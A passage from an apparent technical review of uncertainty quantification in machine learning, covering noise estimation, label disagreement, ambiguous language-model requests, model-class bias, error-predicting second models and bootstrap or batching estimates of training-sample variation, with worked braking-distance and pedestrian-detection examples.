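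The noise variance falls from 16.3 to 7.3 only on average. On wet roads it is 64, so the model without the sensor understated the spread where the car most needs room. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a similar example from property sales. Without the location, a model may put a Park Avenue penthouse's chance of selling near zero, and adding the location moves that chance towards one half.

Adding an input never raises the average noise, but *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) shows that average entropy falls only if the input carries information about the outcome that the existing inputs lack. In its insect-identification example, one specimen needed all three available kinds of data, while another needed only a photograph and the location.

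### A network with a mean and a variance

Training data contain outcomes but no record of how noisy each outcome was. A network can still learn the noise if, like those of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, it outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $s^2(x)$ and trains both with log loss. For a bell curve, apart from a constant, the loss on one example is

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2s^2(x)}+\frac{1}{2}\log s^2(x).$$

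In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed networks that predict a variance as well as a mean, and Kendall and Gal later brought them into modern computer vision. The first term of the loss is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so the network can lower it by predicting the mean more accurately or by predicting a large variance where the errors are large. The second term increases with the predicted variance. Without it, the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere.

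Take an error of 3 metres. With a predicted variance of 1, the loss is 4.5. With a variance of 9 it is 1.6, and with 100 it is 2.3. The minimum is at 9, the squared error. Over many similar inputs, the minimum is at their average squared error, which equals the noise variance if the predicted mean is right. (If the mean is wrong, the variance output absorbs that error as well.)

The predicted variance also affects how the network learns the mean, since the loss divides each squared error by it. An error on an example with a predicted variance of 100 produces a hundredth of the gradient on the mean that an equally large error would with a variance of 1. Kendall and Gal called this learned attenuation and noted that it weakens the effect of wrong labels. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, adding the variance output cut the average relative error from 0.167 to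 0.149. The predicted variance was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, where depth is hard to estimate from a single photograph. In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which avoids dividing by zero.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of this loss in large networks. A large enough network can fit every training example exactly, including its noise. Once the training errors are close to zero, only the second term is left, and training can keep lowering the loss by shrinking the predicted variance towards zero. On new cases the errors return to their normal size, but the predicted variance stays tiny.

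Jordahn and colleagues propose training the mean first, freezing the network, and then fitting the variance on held-out examples, which were not used to train the mean. The variance is a simple function of the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that affects the spread but not the mean. For one molecular energy in the QM9 chemistry data, this gave an average log loss of −3.46, against −2.98 for the best of the networks that had trained both outputs together. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes.) For one other property, it did worse than several of those networks. Jordahn and colleagues also found that many older methods performed well once their variances were corrected using held-out data, so using held-out data probably matters more than the choice of method.

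### Outcomes with two peaks

Even a correct mean and variance can describe the outcome badly. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a fork and will end up about 3 metres to the left or right, with equal probability and a standard deviation of half a metre on either side. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9.25. A bell curve with those values peaks in the middle, where the cyclist almost never goes, and assigns a 26% chance to the strip within a metre of the centre. It assigns only 32% to the two strips, each 2 metres wide, where the cyclist ends up 95% of the time. A car that relied on this curve might avoid the middle and steer into one of the branches.

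A mixture density network outputs several bell curves, each with its own mean, variance and weight, and trains on the log loss of their weighted sum. Two curves would be enough for the cyclist. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) lists drone trajectory prediction and speech synthesis among the uses of these networks, but notes that researchers have seldom studied what goes wrong in training them. Brando and colleagues warn against assuming that outcomes follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution without clear evidence that the assumption is harmless. In their own plots, they used a mixture of infinitely many asymmetric curves.

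### Several labels for one image

A classifier needs no separate variance output, because its probabilities already express the noise. Whether they express it correctly depends on the labels. Suppose ten people label each foggy image, and each time six say "person" and four say "signpost". Many developers would keep only the majority label, so every foggy image would be labelled "person", and log loss would be lowest when the classifier gives "person" a probability of 1.0. If the developers kept one randomly chosen vote per image, the best probability would be 0.6. A soft label of (0.6, 0.4) keeps all the votes and gives the same best probability with less randomness in training.

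Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft and majority labels on three data sets: sentence pairs with 100 votes each, texts rated for politeness with about seven, and ambiguous photographs with about 50. They trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, so that the labels were the main difference. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the distribution of votes on all three data sets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the others. The paper reports an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but its results table gives 13% for the sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for the photographs, which average about 20%. The correlation between the model's entropy and the voters' entropy also improved, though only from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs.

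Without soft labels, a model's uncertainty can be a poor match for human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on single labels and compared them with human votes. On 50.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, all eight models chose the same class while the human voters disagreed. That figure overstates the ambiguity, because a single stray vote counts as disagreement. If each voter made a mistake 1% of the time, 40% of clear images would have at least one wrong vote. The rank correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement are better evidence, because they use the whole distribution of votes. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for single models across the study's two data sets.

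### Wrong labels and uncertain outcomes

Votes measure what people see in an image, which may differ from what was there. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes two approaches to disagreement between voters. Older statistical models, going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assume a hidden true label and estimate how reliable each voter is. Later work treats disagreement as information about ambiguity or differences in judgement. Votes are a reasonable target for politeness, where there may be no fact beyond people's judgements. But whether a scene contains a pedestrian does not depend on anyone's judgement, so six in ten people saying "person" does not mean that six in ten such scenes contain one.

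Gruber and colleagues give the exact effect of wrong labels on a two-class problem. With unlimited data, a model trained on them converges to

$$\text{true probability}+P(\text{false "person"})-P(\text{false "no person"}),$$

with every term taken at the given input. Suppose 90% of scenes behind a certain kind of image contain a person, and labellers get one label in ten wrong whichever class is true. False "person" labels make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the cases and false "no person" labels 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The model therefore learns 0.82, and more data with the same error rate will not move it to 0.90.

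Cleaning the labels would lower the entropy of the model's prediction from 0.68 to 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits come from the scenes themselves, because one in ten images of this kind really contains no person. But careless cleaning can do harm. If a developer treated the "no person" cases as mistakes because they disagree with most similar images, the model would learn a probability of 1.0 that a person is present, instead of the correct 0.9.

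### Ambiguous requests

What a user means can be a missing input too. Someone may ask a language model "Who won the race?" without naming the race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separated this ambiguity from the noise that would remain if the user had been clear. Let $z$ be the full request the user had in mind, and $p_z$ the true distribution of answers to it. Averaging $p_z$ over the requests that could lie behind the words $x$ gives $p$, and $q$ is the model's prediction. For log loss,

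$$\text{expected loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p)]}_{\text{specification uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}.$$

The first two terms add up to $H(p)$, the noise given $x$, as 7.3 and 9 added up to 16.3 for the stopping distance. Specification uncertainty is the expected gain from learning what the user meant.

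If a user asks who won a race and could equally well mean either of two races with different, known winners, specification uncertainty is 1 bit and the residual noise is 0. If the user asks how a fair coin will land, these values are reversed. In both cases $p$ is one half for each answer, so question-and-answer pairs alone cannot separate the two terms. To separate them, Vashurin and colleagues had another language model propose five clarifications of each input, and had several models answer each clarified version. Differences between one model's answers to different clarifications estimate specification uncertainty, and differences between models estimate epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy of one model's answers to one clarification estimates the residual noise.

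One test of the uncertainty estimates used 1,000 passages with the sentences containing the answer removed, paired with the intact passages. Another used 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. The scores below are for five fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen problem case (a passage missing its answer or an ambiguous question) gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level.

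| Uncertainty estimate | Finds damaged passages | Finds ambiguous questions | Finds wrong answers (intact passages) | Finds wrong answers (clear questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Residual noise | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Total entropy, no clarifications | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The separate term helps most with ambiguous questions, where total entropy does no better than chance. For damaged passages the gain is small, and with an ensemble of four different models it almost vanished (0.79 against 0.78). Total entropy was better than any of the three parts at finding wrong answers. In tests on images with grey patches, the specification estimate scored 0.66 and 0.69 at telling large patches from small ones, while no other estimate scored above 0.58.

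The estimate of specification uncertainty is too low if the model that proposes the clarifications omits meanings that users often intend, and too high if it adds implausible ones. Guessed clarifications are also a poor substitute for the missing information. The Gemma models answered 87% of questions correctly with the intact passage and 34% with the damaged one. Averaging over the guessed clarifications raised accuracy on the damaged passage to only 46%.

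### Reducing noise during development

Since noise depends on the inputs, a developer can reduce it by changing them. A sharper camera reduces measurement error, and a second camera at another angle may show what is behind the parked van. A new variable, such as road wetness, helps if it adds information about the outcome. The developer can check this by training with and without the variable on a trial sample and comparing the log loss on held-out cases. But a model with more inputs has more to learn, so epistemic uncertainty can rise, as *JUCAL* notes.

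Other remedies apply to the labels. Gruber and colleagues point out that labelling instructions affect both the bias and the variation of the labels. If half the labellers count a person on a bicycle as a pedestrian and half don't, a clearer rule removes the disagreement without changing the images. To correct wrong labels, the developer can have experts check a sample, or use later video frames in which the object is close enough to identify.

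Collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce the noise. If foggy images have a 0.6 probability of containing a person, an estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 images and about half a point with 10,000, but the next foggy image is as hard to classify as before. Kendall and Gal found the same pattern when they trained on a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D images. The typical depth error fell from 5.76 to 4.62 and then 3.87, and disagreement among the model's sampled predictions fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78. The estimated noise variance hardly changed, at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49.

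## Uncertainty from the choice of model class

More training examples reduce neither the noise in the data nor the error of a model that is too simple for the problem, so the two are easy to confuse. A developer who mistakes this model error for noise may buy a better sensor for a car instead of improving the model.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a car's average braking distance grows with the square of its speed, from 15 metres at 50 km/h to 60 metres at 100 km/h, with a noise variance of 4 at every speed. A developer has data spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 100 km/h and fits a straight line. Even with unlimited data, the line with the lowest expected squared error predicts 20 metres at 50 km/h and 50 metres at 100 km/h. Its squared distance from the true mean, averaged over all speeds, is 20. No line does better, so 20 is the approximation error of the class of straight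 lines. The line matches the true mean at about 21 and 79 km/h, but its prediction at 100 km/h is 10 metres too short.

A neural network can represent this curve almost perfectly, so its approximation error is close to zero. Its predictions may still be too flat, because developers usually regularise networks, for instance with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A model with a single weight shows the effect. Let $s$ be the speed as a fraction of 100 km/h, and let the model predict $ws^2$, so that $w=60$ is exactly right. Training minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda w^2$. With plenty of data, the result is

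$$w=60\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.2+\lambda},$$

where 0.2 is the average of $s^4$. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, $w$ is 48, and the model predicts 48 metres at 100 km/h instead of 60. The approximation error is zero, since the class contains the right answer. The average squared gap of 28.8 is all estimation bias.

The penalty multiplies the weight by 0.8, so it also multiplies the differences between weights fitted to different training sets by 0.8. This reduces the variance of the predictions, the only part of the error that disagreement could measure, to 0.64 of what it would be without the penalty. Jiménez and colleagues stress this side effect. Early stopping and dropout cause estimation bias similar to that from weight decay, and in a Bayesian network the prior pulls the weights towards its centre.

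### When every model agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose a Bayesian version of the straight-line model has a posterior over lines and estimates a single noise variance for all speeds. The posterior standard deviation of the predicted mean at 100 km/h is about 1 metre after 100 recorded stops and about 10 centimetres after 10,000, but the prediction is about 10 metres short in both cases. The posterior gives only the relative plausibility of different lines, not whether a curve would fit better.

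*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, a posterior can concentrate around the best-supported predictor even if the class does not contain the truth, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations. The theorem behind this relies on assumptions that neural networks violate, because many settings of the weights give the same function. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) conclude from the same theory that when the class is wrong, a 95% posterior interval may contain the best model in the class either more often or less often than 95% of the time, so it is unreliable even as a statement about that model.

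Deep ensembles also miss uncertainty from the choice of model class. If we train five copies of the one-weight model on the same data with the same penalty, all five end at $w=48$ regardless of their random starts, so their disagreement is zero.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) tested whether practical methods miss bias in this way. They built 13 partly synthetic data sets for which they could compute the posterior risk, which is a predictor's expected loss over all the functions that could plausibly be the true one given the sample. Unlike the posterior variance, the posterior risk includes the predictor's bias. Most methods' estimates followed the variance more closely than the risk. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution directly on functions, came closest to the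 true values.

### How the error gets into the noise estimate

The missing error often turns up in the noise estimate. Take a network with a mean output $f$ and a variance output $s^2$, and hold $f$ fixed at one input. The expected log loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{A}{2s^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log s^2,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2\mid x].$$

Its derivative with respect to $s^2$ is $-A/(2s^4)+1/(2s^2)$, which is zero when $s^2=A$. The best-fitting variance is therefore the expected squared error around the network's own prediction. Writing $y-f$ as $(y-m)+(m-f)$, where $m$ is the true mean, splits this into two parts, since the cross term averages to zero as before:

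$$s^2=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{true noise}}+\underbrace{(m-f)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}}.$$

(The main text of Jiménez and colleagues' paper prints this identity with the outcome $y$ in place of $m$, which would count the noise twice. Their appendix has the correct version.)

If the developer keeps the straight line and fits a variance for each speed, the fitted variance is 4 + 100 = 104 at 100 km/h and 4 + 25 = 29 at 50 km/h. An engineer reading these values would conclude that braking distances are highly unpredictable at 100 km/h, when their true standard deviation is only 2 metres.

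The inflated variance at least shows that something is wrong at that speed, but a model with one variance for all speeds loses this signal. Its fitted variance is 4 + 20 = 24, which gives a 95% band of about 9.6 metres on either side of the line. The band contains about 96% of all stops, so it passes a check of overall coverage. But at 100 km/h its upper limit is 59.6 metres, and 58% of stops at that speed are longer.

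The learned attenuation that Kendall and Gal described can also make the bias harder to remove. With a predicted variance of 104 instead of 4, an error at 100 km/h produces a gradient on the mean that is 26 times smaller. Several proposals address this, including Nix and Weigend's original suggestion to train only the mean at first. According to Jiménez and colleagues, these changes can improve the mean, but any remaining error still adds to the predicted variance.

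The same happens in classification. Five copies of the pedestrian model that ignores outlines all give every tall pale shape a probability of 0.6, so the entropy split reports 0.97 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even if the outline would settle every case. *JUCAL* notes that ensembles in general count approximation error as noise when the model class is too restricted. A model that cannot use the outline makes the same predictions as one whose inputs lack it, so its error looks like the noise from a missing variable. However, fixing it requires no new input, because the outline is already in the image.

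### A regression with a hard side and an easy side

Jiménez and colleagues looked for this leak in a synthetic problem where they knew the truth. They drew inputs $x$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution and generated outcomes from

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,x^4).$$

Below $x=0.4$, the curve oscillates about seven and a half times with almost no noise. Above 0.4, it descends smoothly, but the noise variance rises to 1. A good decomposition would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high noise on the right.

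A deep ensemble of networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, smoothed over the oscillations on the left side. Its noise estimate there was far too high, and the disagreement between its networks was too low. Increasing the training set from 50 to 100 and then 500 cases improved the noise estimate on the right. On the left, the noise estimate stayed too high and the disagreement shrank further, so the ensemble became more confident in predictions that were still wrong.

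The averages over all test inputs show the same pattern less sharply. With 100 training cases, the ensemble's mean bias was 0.147 and its epistemic estimate was 0.007. The estimate is a variance, so its square root, 0.084, is on the same scale as the bias and a little over half its size. With 500 cases, the bias was 0.100 and the square root of the estimate was 0.063.

With 100 cases, the eight methods compared all had biases between 0.12 and 0.27, but their epistemic estimates ranged from 0.003 to 4.2. The highest came from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve to the posterior around one solution. The true curve stays between −1 and 1, so no prediction within that range could have a squared error above 4. An estimate of 4.2 is a problem for the paper's advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That advice suits deep ensembles better than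 some of the other methods tested.

Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias on the left to regularisation. The settings they list for the ensemble include a limited number of training passes but no weight penalty. Sparse data probably contributed too, because only about 18% of inputs fall below 0.4. A training set of 100 points has about 18 there, or two to three per oscillation.

They also tested the methods on the durations of New York taxi trips, where nobody knows the true noise. In its place, they used the noise estimate of an ensemble trained on all 1.2 million training trips and compared it with estimates from models trained on 1% of them. The estimates differed more where the bias was larger. For the deep ensemble, though, the averages were almost the same, 0.1222 against 0.1218. Both ensembles consist of similar networks, so a bias they all share would inflate both averages and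 not appear in the difference.

### More data and wider networks

Alamri and colleagues used a classification problem with known class probabilities to separate the effect of limited data from that of a limited model class. Each case has two inputs drawn from standard normal distributions, and the log-odds of the positive class are $3\sin 2x_1+2x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2$, so the boundary between the classes is curved. As they changed the data or the model, they tracked the grounding term, which measures the distance of the model's predictions from the truth, and the uncertainty gap, which is the model's average entropy minus the true average entropy.

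Their first experiment compared a neural network with logistic regression as the training set grew. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and could represent the truth almost exactly, while logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary. For each training set, they trained the network from five random starts and kept the run with the lowest training loss, to make optimisation error negligible. They repeated the comparison 100 times at each training set size.

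With few cases, the network was overconfident and far from the truth. More data brought it closer to the truth and made it less certain, until its uncertainty matched that of the true distribution. Logistic regression levelled off at a fixed distance from the truth and remained more uncertain than the true distribution. More data could not remove this extra uncertainty, so by the usual test it would count as noise.

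The second experiment showed that a richer class does remove it. Alamri and colleagues varied the width of the network's two hidden layers from 1 to 64 units, first with 20,000 training cases. Like logistic regression, networks of width 1 and 2 were far from the truth and too uncertain. As the width grew, both the distance from the truth and the surplus uncertainty went to zero.

With only 200 cases, wider networks were steadily more confident, but the distance from the truth was smallest at an intermediate width. The widest could almost memorise the training set. In one example, networks of width 2 and 64 were equally far from the truth, but the narrow one was underconfident and the wide one overconfident. Selecting the width with the lowest predictive uncertainty would have meant choosing the overconfident network.

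Alamri and colleagues also proved that if the best model in a class has a non-zero uncertainty gap, the class does not contain the truth. A gap of zero does not prove that the class contains the truth, because a model can be too certain at some inputs and too uncertain at others, and the two can cancel in the average. In practice, a developer knows neither the best model in the class nor the true entropy, so the result explains the error but cannot be used to test for it.

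### Do wide networks avoid the problem?

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, found that most work leaves the choice of class out of epistemic uncertainty. They considered this acceptable if the class is large enough to contain the truth, but noted that people also do it when the class is too small. For deep networks, the usual justification is the universal approximation theorem, which says that a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Huang and colleagues use it to argue that approximation error is usually negligible for wide networks. Their confidence intervals depend on this, because they are for the prediction that run-averaged training would reach with unlimited data and apply to the Bayes predictor only if the two nearly coincide.

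The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite sample will find them. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error of such networks vanishes, but argue that estimation bias remains because finite data make some regularisation unavoidable. Huang and colleagues' own theory includes a penalty, added for computational stability, that pulls the weights towards their random starting values. Lahlou and colleagues add that the training procedure, including the optimiser and the stopping rule, also restricts which functions a network can reach.

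How much this matters depends on how the penalty changes as the training set grows. Huang and colleagues allow theirs to vary with the size of the set. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model uses $\lambda=0.05$ with 1,000 stops and $\lambda=0.005$ with 10,000. The model's prediction at 100 km/h then rises from 48 to 58.5 metres, while the best straight line still predicts 50. More data can therefore reduce estimation bias if the developer also relaxes the penalty, but reducing approximation error requires a richer model class.

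Some evidence suggests that the problem shrinks with scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* divides a language model's epistemic error into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement in a deep ensemble, and an invisible part, which does not. The two parts shrink at different rates as models grow, so ensembles of larger models capture a larger share of the error, though still not all of it. The argument from universal approximation seems sound for approximation error, but a car acts on the output of a trained network, which can have a large estimation bias even when its approximation error is negligible.

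### Comparing and averaging classes

One way to detect approximation error is to train a richer class and compare it with the original on held-out cases. On new stops, the straight line has an average squared error of 24 and a quadratic curve has 4. The noise is the same for both, so the difference of 20 must come from the line. If the richer class does no better, the remaining error may be noise, or both classes may be unable to represent the same feature of the data. With little data, the richer class may do worse because it overfits, as the widest networks did with 200 cases.

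A developer can also keep several classes and average their predictions. Bayesian model averaging weights each class by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_k p(M_k\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,D,M_k).$$

Differences between classes then count towards the disagreement. At 100 km/h, the line predicts 50 metres and the quadratic 60, so with equal weights the variance between their predictions is 25 square metres. Ten typical stops shift the weights to about 7,800 to 1 in favour of the quadratic, which is the desired result here because the quadratic is correct.

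But the average will put nearly all its weight on one class just as quickly if every class is wrong. Suppose the choice is between the straight line and a constant, which always predicts the overall mean of 20 metres. Ten typical stops favour the line by about 450,000 to 1. The constant then has almost no weight and the disagreement almost vanishes, yet the prediction at 100 km/h is still 10 metres short. Equal weights would preserve the disagreement, but the constant would make the average prediction worse.

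Averaging over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, can reveal estimation bias in the same way. With penalties of 0.05, 0.01 and 0, the one-weight model predicts 48, 57.1 and 60 metres at 100 km/h. Retraining with different seeds would not reveal this spread. But the average is 55 metres, which is 5 metres too short, because every penalty above 0 lowers the prediction. Such a spread shows that the penalty matters, but the true value may lie at the edge of the range or outside it.

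### Checking held-out residuals

A residual is the outcome minus the prediction. Averaging residuals over many similar cases can separate bias from noise, because the noise averages out and leaves the bias. If the developer tests the straight line on 25 new stops near 100 km/h, the average residual will be about 10 metres with a standard error of 0.4 metres, which is clear evidence of bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge, before relying on epistemic estimates in safety-critical uses.

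The check depends on how the developer groups the cases. The line predicts distances that are too long at middle speeds and too short at both ends, so its residuals average zero over all speeds. Speed is an obvious way to group braking distances, but it's much less clear which images are similar enough to group, and a group that is too broad can hide errors in opposite directions. On the left side of the synthetic regression, for example, the true outcomes lie about equally above and below the smoothed prediction, so the average residual over the region would be close to zero. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this symmetry is also why the networks treated their own error as noise.

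### Training a second model to predict the error

Lahlou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the excess risk at a single input. For squared loss, this is $(m-f)^2$, so it includes bias. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), estimates it with a second model. The developer computes the trained model's loss on each held-out case and trains the second model to predict that loss from the input. The prediction $e(x)$ estimates noise plus excess risk, so the developer subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise.

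For the straight line at 100 km/h, $e$ is 104 and $a$ should be 4, leaving the correct value of 100. Finding $a$ is difficult because the variance output fitted around the same line is also 104, which would make the difference zero. Lahlou and colleagues suggest repeated measurements at the same input, such as several stops at exactly the same speed, because their variance doesn't depend on any model. In some problems the developer knows there is no noise, so $a$ is zero. Otherwise, they set $a$ to zero anyway, which makes the estimate an upper bound. A car using that bound would treat a foggy image and an unfamiliar one alike.

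In a demonstration, Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points at both ends of an interval. Its uncertainty band missed the true function badly in the gap between them. After they added five points and refitted the model, its reported uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. A second model trained on the first fit's errors gave more reasonable values and indicated where to collect more data.

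The second model must learn from held-out errors, because errors on the training set are usually too small. It also belongs to a model class, so it can have its own approximation error. When the developer retrains the main model, the errors change and the second model no longer matches them. For systems that keep collecting data, Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model extra inputs, such as the density of training data near the case and the main model's own variance estimate.

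A classifier's probability already implies an expected loss. If it outputs $q$ for "person", its expected squared loss is $q(1-q)$, or 0.24 for an output of 0.6. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a second model can predict the loss better than this only if the classifier fails multicalibration, meaning that its probabilities are systematically wrong within some subgroup of cases that the second model can identify.

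The classifier that gives every tall pale shape 0.6 fails in this way. Its squared loss is 0.16 when the shape is a person and 0.36 when it is a signpost. A second model that uses outlines can predict which loss will occur, but it could equally well correct the classifier. So if a network has a second output that predicts its own loss, either that output adds little or the main output could be better. In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of error prediction grew with the classifier's multicalibration error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that decline to answer some cases. How well such a classifier chooses which cases to decline depends on how well it can predict its own mistakes.

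A second model is most useful if it has information that the first one lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital using an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. The hospital has patients' histories that the classifier never received, and these may show where it tends to fail. But some errors can't be detected from the loss. If a classifier outputs 0.5 for a group of shapes that are all people, its squared loss is 0.25 every time, which is exactly the expected loss implied by its own probability. A second model trained on those losses would therefore not detect the error.

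## Uncertainty from a limited training sample

A developer has only one training set, and another of the same size from the same source would have given different predictions. Averaging the models from every possible training set would remove this variation but not bias. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, estimated the variation for a model that predicts whether a heart-attack patient will die within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with eight inputs, including age and blood pressure, to data from 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, other samples of that size would have given predictions between 15% and 25%. When they used only 500 of the patients, the range was about 0% to 80%.

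The usual performance measure did not reveal this instability. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. This share was 0.80 for the model trained on the full data and 0.82 for the model trained on 500 patients. An average over all patients can be stable even when the predictions for individual patients vary.

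### More data, and more data near the case

A very simple model might look up the training images with a tall pale shape at night and output the share that show a person. If the true probability of a person is $p$ and there are $n$ such images, the variance of the model's output is $p(1-p)/n$. For $p=0.6$, the standard deviation is 15.5 percentage points with 10 images and 1.5 points with 1,000.

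Here $n$ counts only the images of tall shapes at night. If ten of the 100,000 training images are of this kind, adding another 100,000 daytime images leaves the standard deviation at 15.5 points. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in medicine in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. Risk estimates are less certain for people whose combination of characteristics is rare in the data, so a model can be precise for most patients but very imprecise for a minority group.

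Most models share information between cases, so distant examples help to some extent. A straight line has only two free numbers, and every recorded stop helps to determine both. The variance of its prediction at speed $x$ is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{v}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the outcomes around the line, and $\bar x$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the speeds in the training set. For speeds spread evenly from 0 to 100 km/h, the bracket is 1 at 50 km/h and 4 at 100 km/h, so the standard deviation at the edge of the data is twice that in the middle. For a neural network it is much harder to say which examples count as near. Daytime images may help it learn the outline of a person, which is also useful at night.

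The benefit of more data also depends on the network. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond the Loss Curve*, 2026) trained classifiers on synthetic images with known class probabilities, so they could subtract the noise from the log loss. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, the remaining error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 as the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. The remaining error includes all reducible sources, so the transformer's may have come from bias or poor optimisation rather than limited data.

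### Posteriors, resamples and separate subsets

Developers can rarely draw a fresh training set, so they have to estimate the variation from the one they have.

A Bayesian posterior keeps the data fixed and varies the model. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, its spread still approaches the variation between training samples as the data grow, if the model class contains the truth and different weights give different functions. Suppose six of the ten night images show people, and every probability is equally likely under the prior. The posterior standard deviation is then 13.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the actual variation between samples. If 600 of 1,000 images show people, both are 1.5 points.

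Sampling from the posterior of a deep network takes a lot of computation. Jiménez and colleagues note that approximations requiring less computation often cover only the region around one solution and miss quite different solutions that fit the data equally well. The standard posterior also leaves out the randomness of the training run.

In the bootstrap, the developer draws $N$ cases from the training set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The developer then repeats the whole development process on this resample, including the choice of settings, and records the new predictions. Riley and colleagues suggest at least 200 repetitions, which takes little time for a logistic regression but is rarely practical for a large network.

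Averaging the bootstrap predictions can change a decision. In one example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%.

The bootstrap cannot produce cases that the training set lacks. If all ten night images of tall shapes happen to show people, the simple model outputs 1.0 for every resample that contains any of them, so the estimated variation is zero. The posterior under the same flat prior as before would have a mean probability of 92% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

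The developer can avoid resampling by dividing the training set into $K$ parts with no cases in common and training a model on each. The parts are independent samples, and training on all of them takes about as long as training once on the whole set. But each model has only $1/K$ of the data, so its predictions vary more than those of the full model. If variance is inversely proportional to sample size, dividing the measured variance by $K$ corrects for this. For example, if the predictions from ten subsets of 1,000 stops have a variance of 9 square metres, the estimated variance for a model trained on all 10,000 stops is 0.9 square metres. The correction is unreliable if the subsets are so small that some contain no relevant cases. With only ten subsets, the estimated standard deviation is also typically off by about a quarter.

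Huang and colleagues proposed this method, which they call batching, for deep networks in 2021, and later used it to build confidence intervals around corrected networks. They also proposed influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one training example had more weight. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried influence functions on handwritten digits and got uncertainty estimates about ten times smaller than those from Monte Carlo dropout. They suspect the estimates were low because using a single trained network left out procedural variation.

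### Crossing data sets with seeds

Networks trained on different resamples usually have different seeds too, so their spread mixes training-sample and procedural variation. A two-way design separates them:

1. Obtain $D$ training sets of the same size, from a simulator, by bootstrapping or by splitting a larger set.
2. Train $S$ networks with different seeds on each training set, which makes $D\times S$ networks.
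3. At the input of interest, compute the mean and the variance of the $S$ predictions for each training set.
4. Average the $D$ variances. This gives the procedural variation, $V_P$.
5. Compute the variance of the $D$ means, and subtract $V_P/S$. This gives the training-sample variation, $V_D$.

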